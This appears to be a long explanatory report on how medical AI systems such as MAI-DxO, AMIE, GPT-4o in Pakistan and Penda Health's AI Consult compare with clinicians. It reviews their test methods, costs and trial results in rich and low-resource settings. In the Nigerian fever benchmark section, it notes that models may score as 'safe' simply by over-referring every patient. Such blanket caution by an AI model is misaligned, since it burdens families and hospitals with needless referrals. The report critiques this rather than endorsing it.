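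The gap between AI and doctors is largest on stepwise cases. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described Microsoft's test and its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Science* published a revised study under the same title on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft announced it as *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

The hardest cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. One begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and has not improved on antibiotics. The doctor or AI system may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

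A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the complete case and gives out only what a clinician could have learned from the question asked or the test ordered. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. In early trials, it answered "not available" whenever a test was not mentioned in the published case, which revealed to the person ordering it that they were pursuing the wrong line of investigation. Nori and colleagues then had it make up a plausible result instead. Doctors who checked 508 of its answers thought eight might be problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

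Another model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that any missing detail would hardly change the patient's treatment. For the preprint, Microsoft's own doctors regraded 112 answers and disagreed with the grading model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. The grading therefore seems reliable, although an outside check would be more convincing.

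MAI-DxO is not a new language model. It is a set of instructions and programs that makes an existing one play five doctors in turn:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that doesn't fit.
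- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, asks a question or orders tests, then debates again with the results, until it is confident enough to commit to a diagnosis. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a case from the published study. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-5 investigated a nerve disorder, ordered several tests and ended with a vague mixture of causes. With the panel's structure, the same model linked the gum and tooth problems to a past stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

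In the preprint, each visit costs a flat $300, which covers any number of questions and examination findings until the next order for tests. A language model translates each test into American hospital billing codes and looks up the price in one large health system's 2023 price list. So a case with a round of questions, a blood test and another round of questions costs $600 plus the price of the blood test. One version of the panel is also given its running total and the estimated price of each order, and can cancel tests to stay within a budget.

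On the 304 hard cases, 字母榜 reports these results from the 2026 study:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who could consult references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 with the panel and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Doctors who couldn't look anything up scored 22%. On a second set of 325 emergency cases, which were more typical, MAI-DxO was right in 80% and doctors in 47%.

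GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 points by which the system beat doctors who had references on the hard cases. The panel mainly cut the cost of tests. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the panel's gains on emergency cases were limited. According to Blanco's *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (2026), the results held or improved slightly when Microsoft switched to the newer GPT-5.5 without changing the panel. This is encouraging for poorer health systems, which could get most of the accuracy from a strong general model without buying a special diagnostic product.

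### What changed after the 2025 preprint

The preprint's main finding was that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, scored 19.9% on average, and the best scored 41%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they were all generalists and had worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which doctors would not normally do with a baffling patient.

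Nori and colleagues replied in the preprint that they had banned searching because the cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer. Some search engines also display AI-written summaries, so the researchers might have been testing AI against AI. These are good reasons for the ban, but they don't make the comparison more realistic. The 2026 study deals with the objection better by reporting doctors' scores both with and without references. References raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to MAI-DxO. The rules had therefore made doctors look worse than they are, but most of the AI's lead remained.

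The researchers also replaced OpenAI's o3 model with GPT-5 and added the emergency cases, but accuracy barely changed. The standard panel scored 81.9% with o3 and 83.2% with GPT-5, and the preprint's most accurate version, which ran several panels side by side, had already reached 85.5%. These results may mean that the remaining cases are nearly impossible to solve from the information given.

Whether AI saves money depends on the version. In both years the standard panel cost more per patient than doctors did, at $4,735 compared with $2,963 in the preprint. A version with a budget cost less than doctors in both years, as did versions in the preprint that ordered no tests. Doctors who could use references in 2026 spent more than the doctors in 2025, perhaps because looking things up gave them more diseases to test for.

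The preprint also provides fairly strong evidence that the models' results did not depend on having seen the published cases in training. The researchers held back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on these as on the rest. The doctors of 2025 worked only on these 56 cases, while the models were scored on all 304. This mismatch did not favour the AI, because the models tended to do slightly better on the 56.

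### Several visits with the same patient

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AMIE could also manage a disease over time after diagnosing it. Actors played patients in 100 multi-visit scenarios, and both AMIE and 21 primary care doctors could use clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs. For the first visit, 95% of AMIE's management plans were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans.

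These scenarios resemble the work of a clinic more closely than diagnostic puzzles do. Most primary care involves choosing a treatment, checking whether it worked and changing it if it didn't, often for diseases that are easy to diagnose. A system that works from guidelines could also, in principle, use those of the country where the patient lives. AMIE achieved the result with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model from 2024, so this performance doesn't require the most powerful AI.

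In another simulation, Saab and colleagues (2026) let patients send AMIE photographs of their skin, heart tracings and medical documents. AMIE listed the right disease among its top three in 80% of consultations, compared with 68% for primary care doctors. Google has since begun testing AMIE with real patients in Boston.

### What the tests leave out

In all of these tests, someone has already found the important facts and written them down. A full written case contains few of the irrelevant complaints, gaps and contradictions of a real visit. Stepwise cases reveal facts only on request, but each answer is still clear and in clinical language. Even the emergency cases in Microsoft's test are similar in form to discharge summaries, according to the project's website, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know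 what was wrong.

Summarising a confusing case accurately is a large part of a doctor's skill. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) writes that many people assumed until recently that this skill would remain distinctly human. He expects AI to master it too, though he is otherwise sceptical of plans to replace doctors. Current tests may miss part of this skill. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* warns that a model with near-perfect scores on medical knowledge may still do poorly on SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions about how a new and perhaps conflicting finding should change a doctor's opinion. Safety scores on NOHARM, a test of harmful advice, also correlated only moderately with knowledge scores.

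Nobody examines a patient in these tests either. Microsoft's gatekeeper always has a finding to give when someone asks what a doctor felt or heard. In a clinic, a health worker has to count a child's breaths or press on the abdomen, and may do it badly or not at all. A model can't recognise fast breathing if nobody has counted the breaths. The simulated consultations with AMIE have the same limit, since a photograph can show a rash but can't replace an examination of the abdomen.

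Testing doctors through text chat probably lowered their scores. Most had never typed questions to patients in a chat window, and they could not see how ill someone looked or hear hesitation in an answer. A language model works in text all the time. None of these trials measured the effect of the format, so it could account for some of AMIE's lead. The format is a less plausible explanation for the 47-point gap on Microsoft's hard cases, where everyone received the same information as text.

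The choice of cases matters more, and doctors' scores depend heavily on it. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in somebody healthy, because every patient in Microsoft's hard set was seriously or unusually ill, and that success on rare diseases may not carry over to common ones. Like Microsoft's second set, the 574 cases used by Ferber and colleagues (2026) were emergency cases from American hospital records, but they were limited to eight diagnoses. In the 311 cases that both tried, doctors got 78.1% right and the AI 87.8%. The AI's lead was 47 percentage points on the rarest diseases, 33 on a broad range of emergency cases and about 10 on a short list of diagnoses. The last figure comes from older models, so it may understate what AI can do now, but a smaller advantage would not be surprising on familiar diseases, which are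 what most patients in a primary care clinic have.

Critics also object that the doctors were generalists. Puzzling cases normally go to a specialist or a team, and EconoTimes points out that Microsoft compared its system with neither. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master such a range of diseases, and that models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They leave open whether models should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. They also argue that their results suggest gains for clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places.

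These tests don't establish that AI equals the world's leading clinicians, because no leading cardiologist competed on heart cases. But for the patients of a rural nurse who has no cardiologist to call, it matters whether the model knows more than the nurse, and a model that beats experienced American and British generalists probably does. The comparison with generalists may even understate the possible benefit in such a clinic, since its staff have much less training than the doctors in these studies.

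The tests are harder to transfer to a rural clinic. Even the lower-cost version of MAI-DxO used about $2,241 worth of visits and tests per patient at American prices, many times what such a clinic could spend, and most of the scans and biopsies wouldn't be available there anyway. In the preprint, the best off-the-shelf models ordered $4,000 to $7,900 of care and were right in 70–79% of hard cases, while models that ordered very little were right in only 30–50%. The models that ordered little were also weaker, so the lack of tests explains only part of the difference. How much a missing test matters depends on the disease. A health worker who suspected scurvy could give vitamin C and see whether the gums healed, but one who suspected lymphoma would still need a biopsy.

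## Do the models do as well on the questions and in the languages of poorer countries?

Most of the cases on which models have beaten doctors came from American or British medicine. Models also learn mainly from text written in rich countries, which reflects those countries' diseases, drugs and laboratories. A doctor in Boston rarely needs to consider malaria unless a feverish patient has been travelling. In Nigeria, malaria, typhoid, pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) can all start with a similar fever. A health centre can treat simple malaria with tablets, but bacterial meningitis kills more than a fifth of patients who don't get hospital treatment quickly.

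Medically sound advice can also be wrong for a particular clinic. National guidelines differ on which drug to try first, and a rural clinic may not stock the recommended one. The University of Melbourne's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* describes a comparison in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors. But the chatbots recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases and unsuitable drugs in more than half. For a patient wheezing from asthma, a chatbot sometimes suggested antibiotics or a CT scan. A clinic without a scanner can't do the scan, and a family that pays for its own medicines may waste money on the antibiotics.

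Many health workers and most of their patients speak languages that make up very little of the text models train on, so a model may understand those languages less well or write them badly.

### Questions from community health workers in Rwanda

The largest test of these concerns comes from Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers in four districts to describe typical patients and say what they wanted to know about them. They spoke their questions into a phone app in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions, of which local nurses accepted 5,609. About a fifth of these were about malaria, and many others were about pregnancy and newborn babies.

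These questions are closer to real work than exam questions are, but tidier than those a tool would receive in daily use. The health workers had a day's training in presenting cases and were told to include details such as the patient's age and sex. The nurses rejected questions that lacked necessary information or that they couldn't hear properly. Linguists then corrected the computer's transcripts and translations. The models were therefore not tested on vague questions or misheard words.

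The researchers recruited 14 general practitioners with two to five years' experience and six senior nurses with at least five to answer the questions. Each question went to one clinician, who could read it and listen to the recording, then type or dictate a reply in English or Kinyarwanda. The general practitioners earned about $5.43 per answer and the nurses $3.80. The setup imitated a telephone advice service, which the health workers did not have. The clinicians could not ask follow-up questions, and the flat fee per answer gave them little reason to write long answers.

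Five models answered the same questions. Six senior Rwandan doctors, working in two groups, then compared the models' answers with the clinicians' on a random sample of 524 questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 measures:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accurate knowledge
- logical reasoning
- absence of irrelevant content
- absence of important omissions
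- how severe any harm from the advice could be
- how likely such harm was
- clarity
- understanding of the local context
- absence of bias against groups of patients

Two doctors scored each answer separately and then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. They couldn't resolve their differences on 18 questions, which left 506. These are the averages for the questions in English:

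| Model | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

Gemini beat the general practitioners, whose average was therefore about 3.7, by an average of 0.83 points. Every model beat the clinicians on every measure, including understanding of the local context. Gemini was also more consistent across topics than the nurses. Its averages ranged from 4.32 to 4.63, while theirs ranged from 3.24 on family planning to 4.08 on maternal and newborn care. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

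### Did the scoring favour long answers?

One published example shows how much a clinician's answer and Gemini's could differ. A health worker had taken a 52-year-old woman to a quiet place after she began speaking loudly at an event commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The clinician replied in a few lines that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini wrote several hundred words on how to calm her, which questions to avoid and where to refer her. It also suggested checking whether she had enough to eat, since she weighed only 38 kilograms. Gemini's reply gives the health worker something to do straight away, but the health worker would have to find the urgent parts among remarks on traditional healing and the courts that tried genocide suspects.

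Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that the raters seemed to prefer the models' full, structured answers. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including what mattered. Busy clinicians may well know more than they write down, so part of the models' lead probably reflects effort rather than knowledge. Fuller answers are still an advantage if the alternative is a hurried colleague on the telephone, but they are weaker evidence that the models have better judgement.

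The models also scored higher than the clinicians for avoiding irrelevant content, the one measure on which short answers should have an advantage. Almost everything in the models' long answers may have been useful, or the raters may have been so impressed by fluent, well-organised replies that they gave them higher marks on every measure. The format must also have made it easy to guess which answers came from a model.

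A follow-up, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), measured how much length mattered to six clinicians who rated answers to the Rwandan questions. When an answer was longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied in length, the odds of a higher score rose by 20%. This modest effect probably accounts for only a small part of a gap of 0.83 points. The clinicians were also biased towards answers written by humans, which would have worked against the models. However, they agreed only weakly with one another, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best models and the clinicians is too large to dismiss for this reason.

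The raters were doctors, and nobody tested whether the health workers could understand the advice or carry it out. Rutunda and colleagues note that health workers might not follow it.

### Answers in Kinyarwanda, and what they cost

For about a fifth of the sample, the questions, the models' answers and the doctors' ratings were all in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. This loss is small compared with the difference between the best and worst models in English, so a health ministry would gain more by choosing a strong model than by translating every question into English.

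This is encouraging for other African languages, but Kinyarwanda has millions of speakers, and the result may not hold for smaller languages. It also depended on the linguists, who corrected the translations before the models received them. A local program translated the first 2,784 questions into English, and the linguists left only 586 of them unchanged. After the researchers switched to GPT-4o, the linguists left 2,711 of the remaining 2,825 or so unchanged. Translation into English no longer seems a serious obstacle for Kinyarwanda. Speech recognition may still be one, since a tool that transcribes a child's age wrongly could give the wrong dose.

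An answer from a model cost $0.0035 in English and about a quarter more, $0.0044, in Kinyarwanda. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Kinyarwanda needs more tokens for the same content, an average of 1,173 per response compared with 905 in English. Both answers still cost less than half a cent, and even the nurses' answers cost more than 800 times as much.

The main expense is paying people. The researchers paid linguists about $1.13 for each question they reviewed and doctors $9.17 for each assessment. If each of Rwanda's around 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having doctors check the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that fee.

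A cheaper option is to have models check the answers. Williams and colleagues tried five. The most expensive, Claude 4.1 Opus, cost about 12 cents per answer and came closest to the clinicians' scores, but it matched them on only four of the 11 measures. All five models gave nearly every answer full marks for avoiding bias against groups of patients, including answers in which the clinicians saw bias. Four of the five were also further from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda, although for one of them the difference could be chance. The models therefore seem better at answering health workers' questions than at judging the answers, and a ministry would still need local clinicians to check at least a sample.

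### Doctors in Pakistan

The Rwandan researchers compared models with clinicians, but did not test whether clinicians do better with a model's help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial that did, by a team in Pakistan that later tested how doctors respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Sixty doctors first took a course on using language models. Half could then consult GPT-4o while they worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. The others could use anything except a language model, including medical databases and Google without its AI summaries. Fifty-eight doctors finished the trial.

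Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case. The gain in score was much larger than the two points that GPT-4 added for American doctors in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

There are two plausible reasons for the difference. The Pakistani doctors had taken a course on using the model and checking its output, which lasted 20 hours according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. They also started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement. The trial can't separate the two explanations because both groups took the course. If low starting scores are the main reason, AI could help most where care is weakest, as its advocates hope. If the course is the main reason, a health system has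 to pay for 20 hours of every doctor's time before it sees the benefit.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it, and its help closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model. But in 31% of cases the doctors did better than the model. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor may be able to overrule the model in such cases, but a community health worker with a few weeks' training is less likely to notice what it has overlooked.

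### Fever in Nigeria

A health worker who sees a patient with a fever must first decide whether to treat the patient at the health centre or refer them to a hospital. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *IyàwóBench*, tested six models on this decision. They used 200 computer-generated cases, based on summary statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State. Each case lists facts such as temperature, breathing rate, symptoms and malaria test result, and the model must choose between referral within an hour, referral the same day and treatment at the centre. The table shows how often each model chose correctly, and how many of the 100 emergencies it would have kept at the centre.

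| Model | Right level of care | Emergencies kept at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% | 0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% | 0 |

The zeros are weak evidence that the models are safe. Qwen and GPT OSS almost never gave an answer in the required form, and the scoring treated a missing answer as safe. Both tend to reason at length before they answer, so the test's limit of 150 tokens per reply may have cut them off. The safety score also does not penalise a model for sending a patient with meningitis to hospital later in the day instead of at once. With 100 emergencies, a true error rate of up to about 3.6% could still produce no errors in the test.

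Caution alone could also explain the result, as Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the cases are emergencies, so a program that replied "refer now" to everyone would make no dangerous errors and get 50% right, which is better than two of the Llama models did. But it would be useless in a clinic. Sending children with simple malaria to a distant hospital takes a day of each family's time, makes them pay for transport, and fills the hospital with patients who don't need it. The researchers plan to measure needless referrals in a later version.

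The correct answers are uncertain because one author set them all without a panel of doctors, and the published totals are inconsistent. The list of diseases has 47 cases of simple malaria for treatment at the centre, but the summary counts only 40 cases in total at that level. The same author founded a company whose product runs on Claude Sonnet, the top-ranked model. The paper attributes Claude's lead partly to built-in guidelines and careful instructions, but all six models received identical instructions, so the test provides no evidence for that explanation.

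The benchmark shows that models differ widely on a common African problem. Llama 3.1 8B, which might be small enough to run offline on a local computer or phone, made the wrong choice in about six out of ten cases.

### Training a model for local use

Developers can try to improve a small model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the work it will do. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots for mothers, fine-tuned two versions of the same Llama 3.1 8B, one for maternal health and one for vaccination (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026).

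They used a cheap method called low-rank adaptation. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. The method leaves these tables alone and learns a small correction to each of them:

new weights = old weights + 2 × (B × A)

A typical table in this model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the full table. Training so few numbers takes much less computing power, so a small organisation can use the method.

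Two Nigerian doctors compared each new model with the original on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 and flagged medical errors, unsafe advice and advice that didn't suit the setting.

| | Original model | HelpMum's model |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal health: average score | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| Maternal health: serious problems flagged | 14 | 7 |
| Vaccination: average score | 4.25 | 4.03 |
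| Vaccination: serious problems flagged | 13 | 38 |

The maternal model improved by 4.9%, and the vaccination model got 5.2% worse. Flags for unsafe advice on vaccination rose from 3 to 15, and most concerned how to keep vaccines cold. Ajibade and colleagues mainly blame the training data. The maternal model was trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers, about a third of which came from material that clinicians had prepared. The vaccination model was trained on about 9,000, with no contribution from clinicians, and GPT-4o had written 89% of them from web pages. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets differed in size and subject as well as quality, so the comparison can't confirm it. Both doctors work for HelpMum, although hiding the models' names should have limited any bias.

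Even the successful version gained only 0.2 points, and the researchers didn't compare it with a stronger general model. In Rwanda, Meditron, a model adapted for medicine, came last among the five models, more than half a point behind Gemini. That suggests a clinic with an internet connection would do better to use a strong general model and give it the national guidelines with each question, as Google did with AMIE. Replacing a guideline document is also easier than retraining a model when the recommended malaria drug changes.

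### From prepared questions to recorded visits

The next step in Rwanda is to let a model work from actual consultations instead of prepared questions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 consultations by about 100 community health workers in two districts. Health workers in one district already use a phone app that takes them through a fixed series of questions, while those in the other use paper guidelines.

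Software turns each recording into text and translates it into English. The researchers remove the health worker's decision and give the rest to GPT-4, which decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Panels of three Rwandan doctors read the same transcript and agree on whether the patient needed referral. The study mainly measures how often the health worker and the model each made the right decision. The health worker never sees the model's advice, so a mistake in it can't harm anyone, but the study also can't show whether the advice would change what health workers do.

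A recording is a harder test than a prepared question because it contains only what people say aloud. If a health worker silently counts a child's breaths, neither the model nor the doctors on the panel get the result, so the doctors may mark a health worker wrong for referring a child who plainly looked ill. A second analysis reduces this problem by adding what happened to the patient over the next 5 to 14 days. The study leaves out emergencies, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom a wrong decision is most dangerous.

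The researchers chose the number of visits by assuming that health workers make the right referral decision 73.3% of the time. That figure comes from the Rwandan question study, where it measures how well general practitioners' written answers agreed with medical consensus. Menon and colleagues expect the health workers to do worse, which would make the model's advantage easier to detect. They started recording in July 2025 and planned to have results by that December, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

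## Do patients fare better when health workers use a model?

Unlike the health workers in the Rwandan study, clinical officers in Nairobi have been able to get a model's comments during patient visits since 2024. Two large studies have compared officers who had these comments with colleagues who didn't. Both took place at Penda Health, a Kenyan social enterprise whose 16 clinics in and around the city treat more than 1,000 patients a day in total. The clinics are open day and night and have their own laboratories and pharmacies.

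### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, grew out of two earlier attempts. In 2019 and 2020 the company added fixed rules to its electronic records to remind officers what to do for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the rules covered only a few of the problems patients bring. In February 2024, Penda let officers click a button to ask a language model for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

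The version Penda introduced in January 2025 checks every visit without waiting for a request:

1. The officer types into the patient's electronic record as usual. It has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.
2. When the officer finishes a field and moves on, the software sends everything typed so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
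3. The software adds standing instructions, which describe the diseases common in Kenya, summarise the guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each colour of alert.
4. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
5. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert fills a pop-up window, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.
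6. The officer changes the record or leaves it as it is. After a change, the model checks again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom a clinical officer had diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis, and whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis didn't explain the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency to the record. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a more serious case, in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

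Much of the design work concerned the timing and number of alerts. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. Officers also stop reading alerts when they see too many, and early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that a busy clinic would never fill, and for missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

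### Fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits. The error doesn't affect the results.

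To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know that AI Consult existed or which officers had used it. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The study's main period began on 1 March. The error rates below are calculated from the relative reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

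| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits, a useful gain for software that comments on all kinds of complaints. But the doctors still found fault with about half of the treatment plans that officers wrote with its help.

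The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them rated the same record in 1,387 cases, and their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the error rates doubtful, but it is less of a problem for the comparison between groups, because a doctor who doesn't know which group a record belongs to will be too strict or too lenient with both. A larger limitation, which Abaluck and colleagues point out, is that the doctors can't see from a record what the officer overlooked or chose not to write down.

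OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors were its employees, and most of the others worked for Penda. The raters did not know which group each record came from, which protects against the most obvious bias, and the researchers published their code. Even so, both organizations had an interest in the result, OpenAI because it sells the model and Penda because the tool was its own.

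Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* says the study felt like a turning point to people in global development, but warns against celebrating too early. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce this difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

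### What coaching changed

In the first month, many officers ignored the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's final check still found a serious problem. It measured this in both groups by also running the software for officers without the tool, but not showing them the alerts. At the start the share was 35–40% in both groups, so officers who could see the red alerts corrected hardly more problems than those who couldn't.

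Penda then began coaching the officers who had the tool. At each clinic, a respected colleague explained the tool's strengths and weaknesses, using real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers told officers how often they left visits in red and how they ranked among their peers, and praised those who did well. They also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because an alert about a prescription comes too late once the patient has collected the drugs. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

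The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed a technical fault in the first month that had delayed the alerts, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. Still, if officers weren't acting on the alerts, getting them to do so probably helped.

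The share of visits in which the first check triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, while it held steady in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught the officers better medicine, but the officers may also have learned what to type to avoid alerts.

The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. At 1,000 visits a day, that would add more than 50 hours of officers' time daily. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink as officers get used to the tool.

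A patient's life can depend on whether staff notice an alert. During the first month, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died, and Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen the alerts.

### The randomised trial

Before the results of the next study came out, Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the non-profit health organisation PATH, warned that a model can be more accurate than a doctor without benefiting patients. Global Washington's *AI with Accountability* quotes him as saying that this had happened "time and time again" when health services adopted AI. PATH sponsored a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, to find out whether the same would happen at Penda.

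The trial was more independent than the 2025 study, but not fully independent. Researchers from Kenya's main medical research institute and the University of Birmingham helped lead it. Three authors worked for Penda, and two of them held stock options in it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). All of an officer's patients were therefore in the same arm, which makes this a cluster-randomised trial. If patients had been randomised instead, an officer who saw the advice for one patient might have applied it to another in the arm without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, excluding routine check-ups and patients who needed emergency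 treatment.

Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family doctors then reviewed each reported problem. Neither group knew which officers had the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event. Safety events ranged from an unsuitable prescription or a missed diagnosis to death, so the main outcome includes some mistakes by the officer as well as harm to the patient.

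Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Odds are almost the same as risk for an event this rare, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

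### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

Treatment failures were slightly more common with AI Consult, but the adjusted ratio favours it. This is why NPR can correctly report a 23% decrease in treatment failures while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* correctly gives raw rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

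The likely reason is that the clinics contributed patients unevenly to the two arms. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the other, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, regardless of which officer treats the patient, the AI arm starts at a disadvantage.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this works. At each clinic, the tool prevents a quarter of the failures.

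| | Patients with AI | Failures with AI | Patients without AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 2,500 | 75 (3.0%) | 1,500 | 60 (4.0%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 1,500 | 9 (0.6%) | 2,500 | 20 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 84 (2.1%) | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) |

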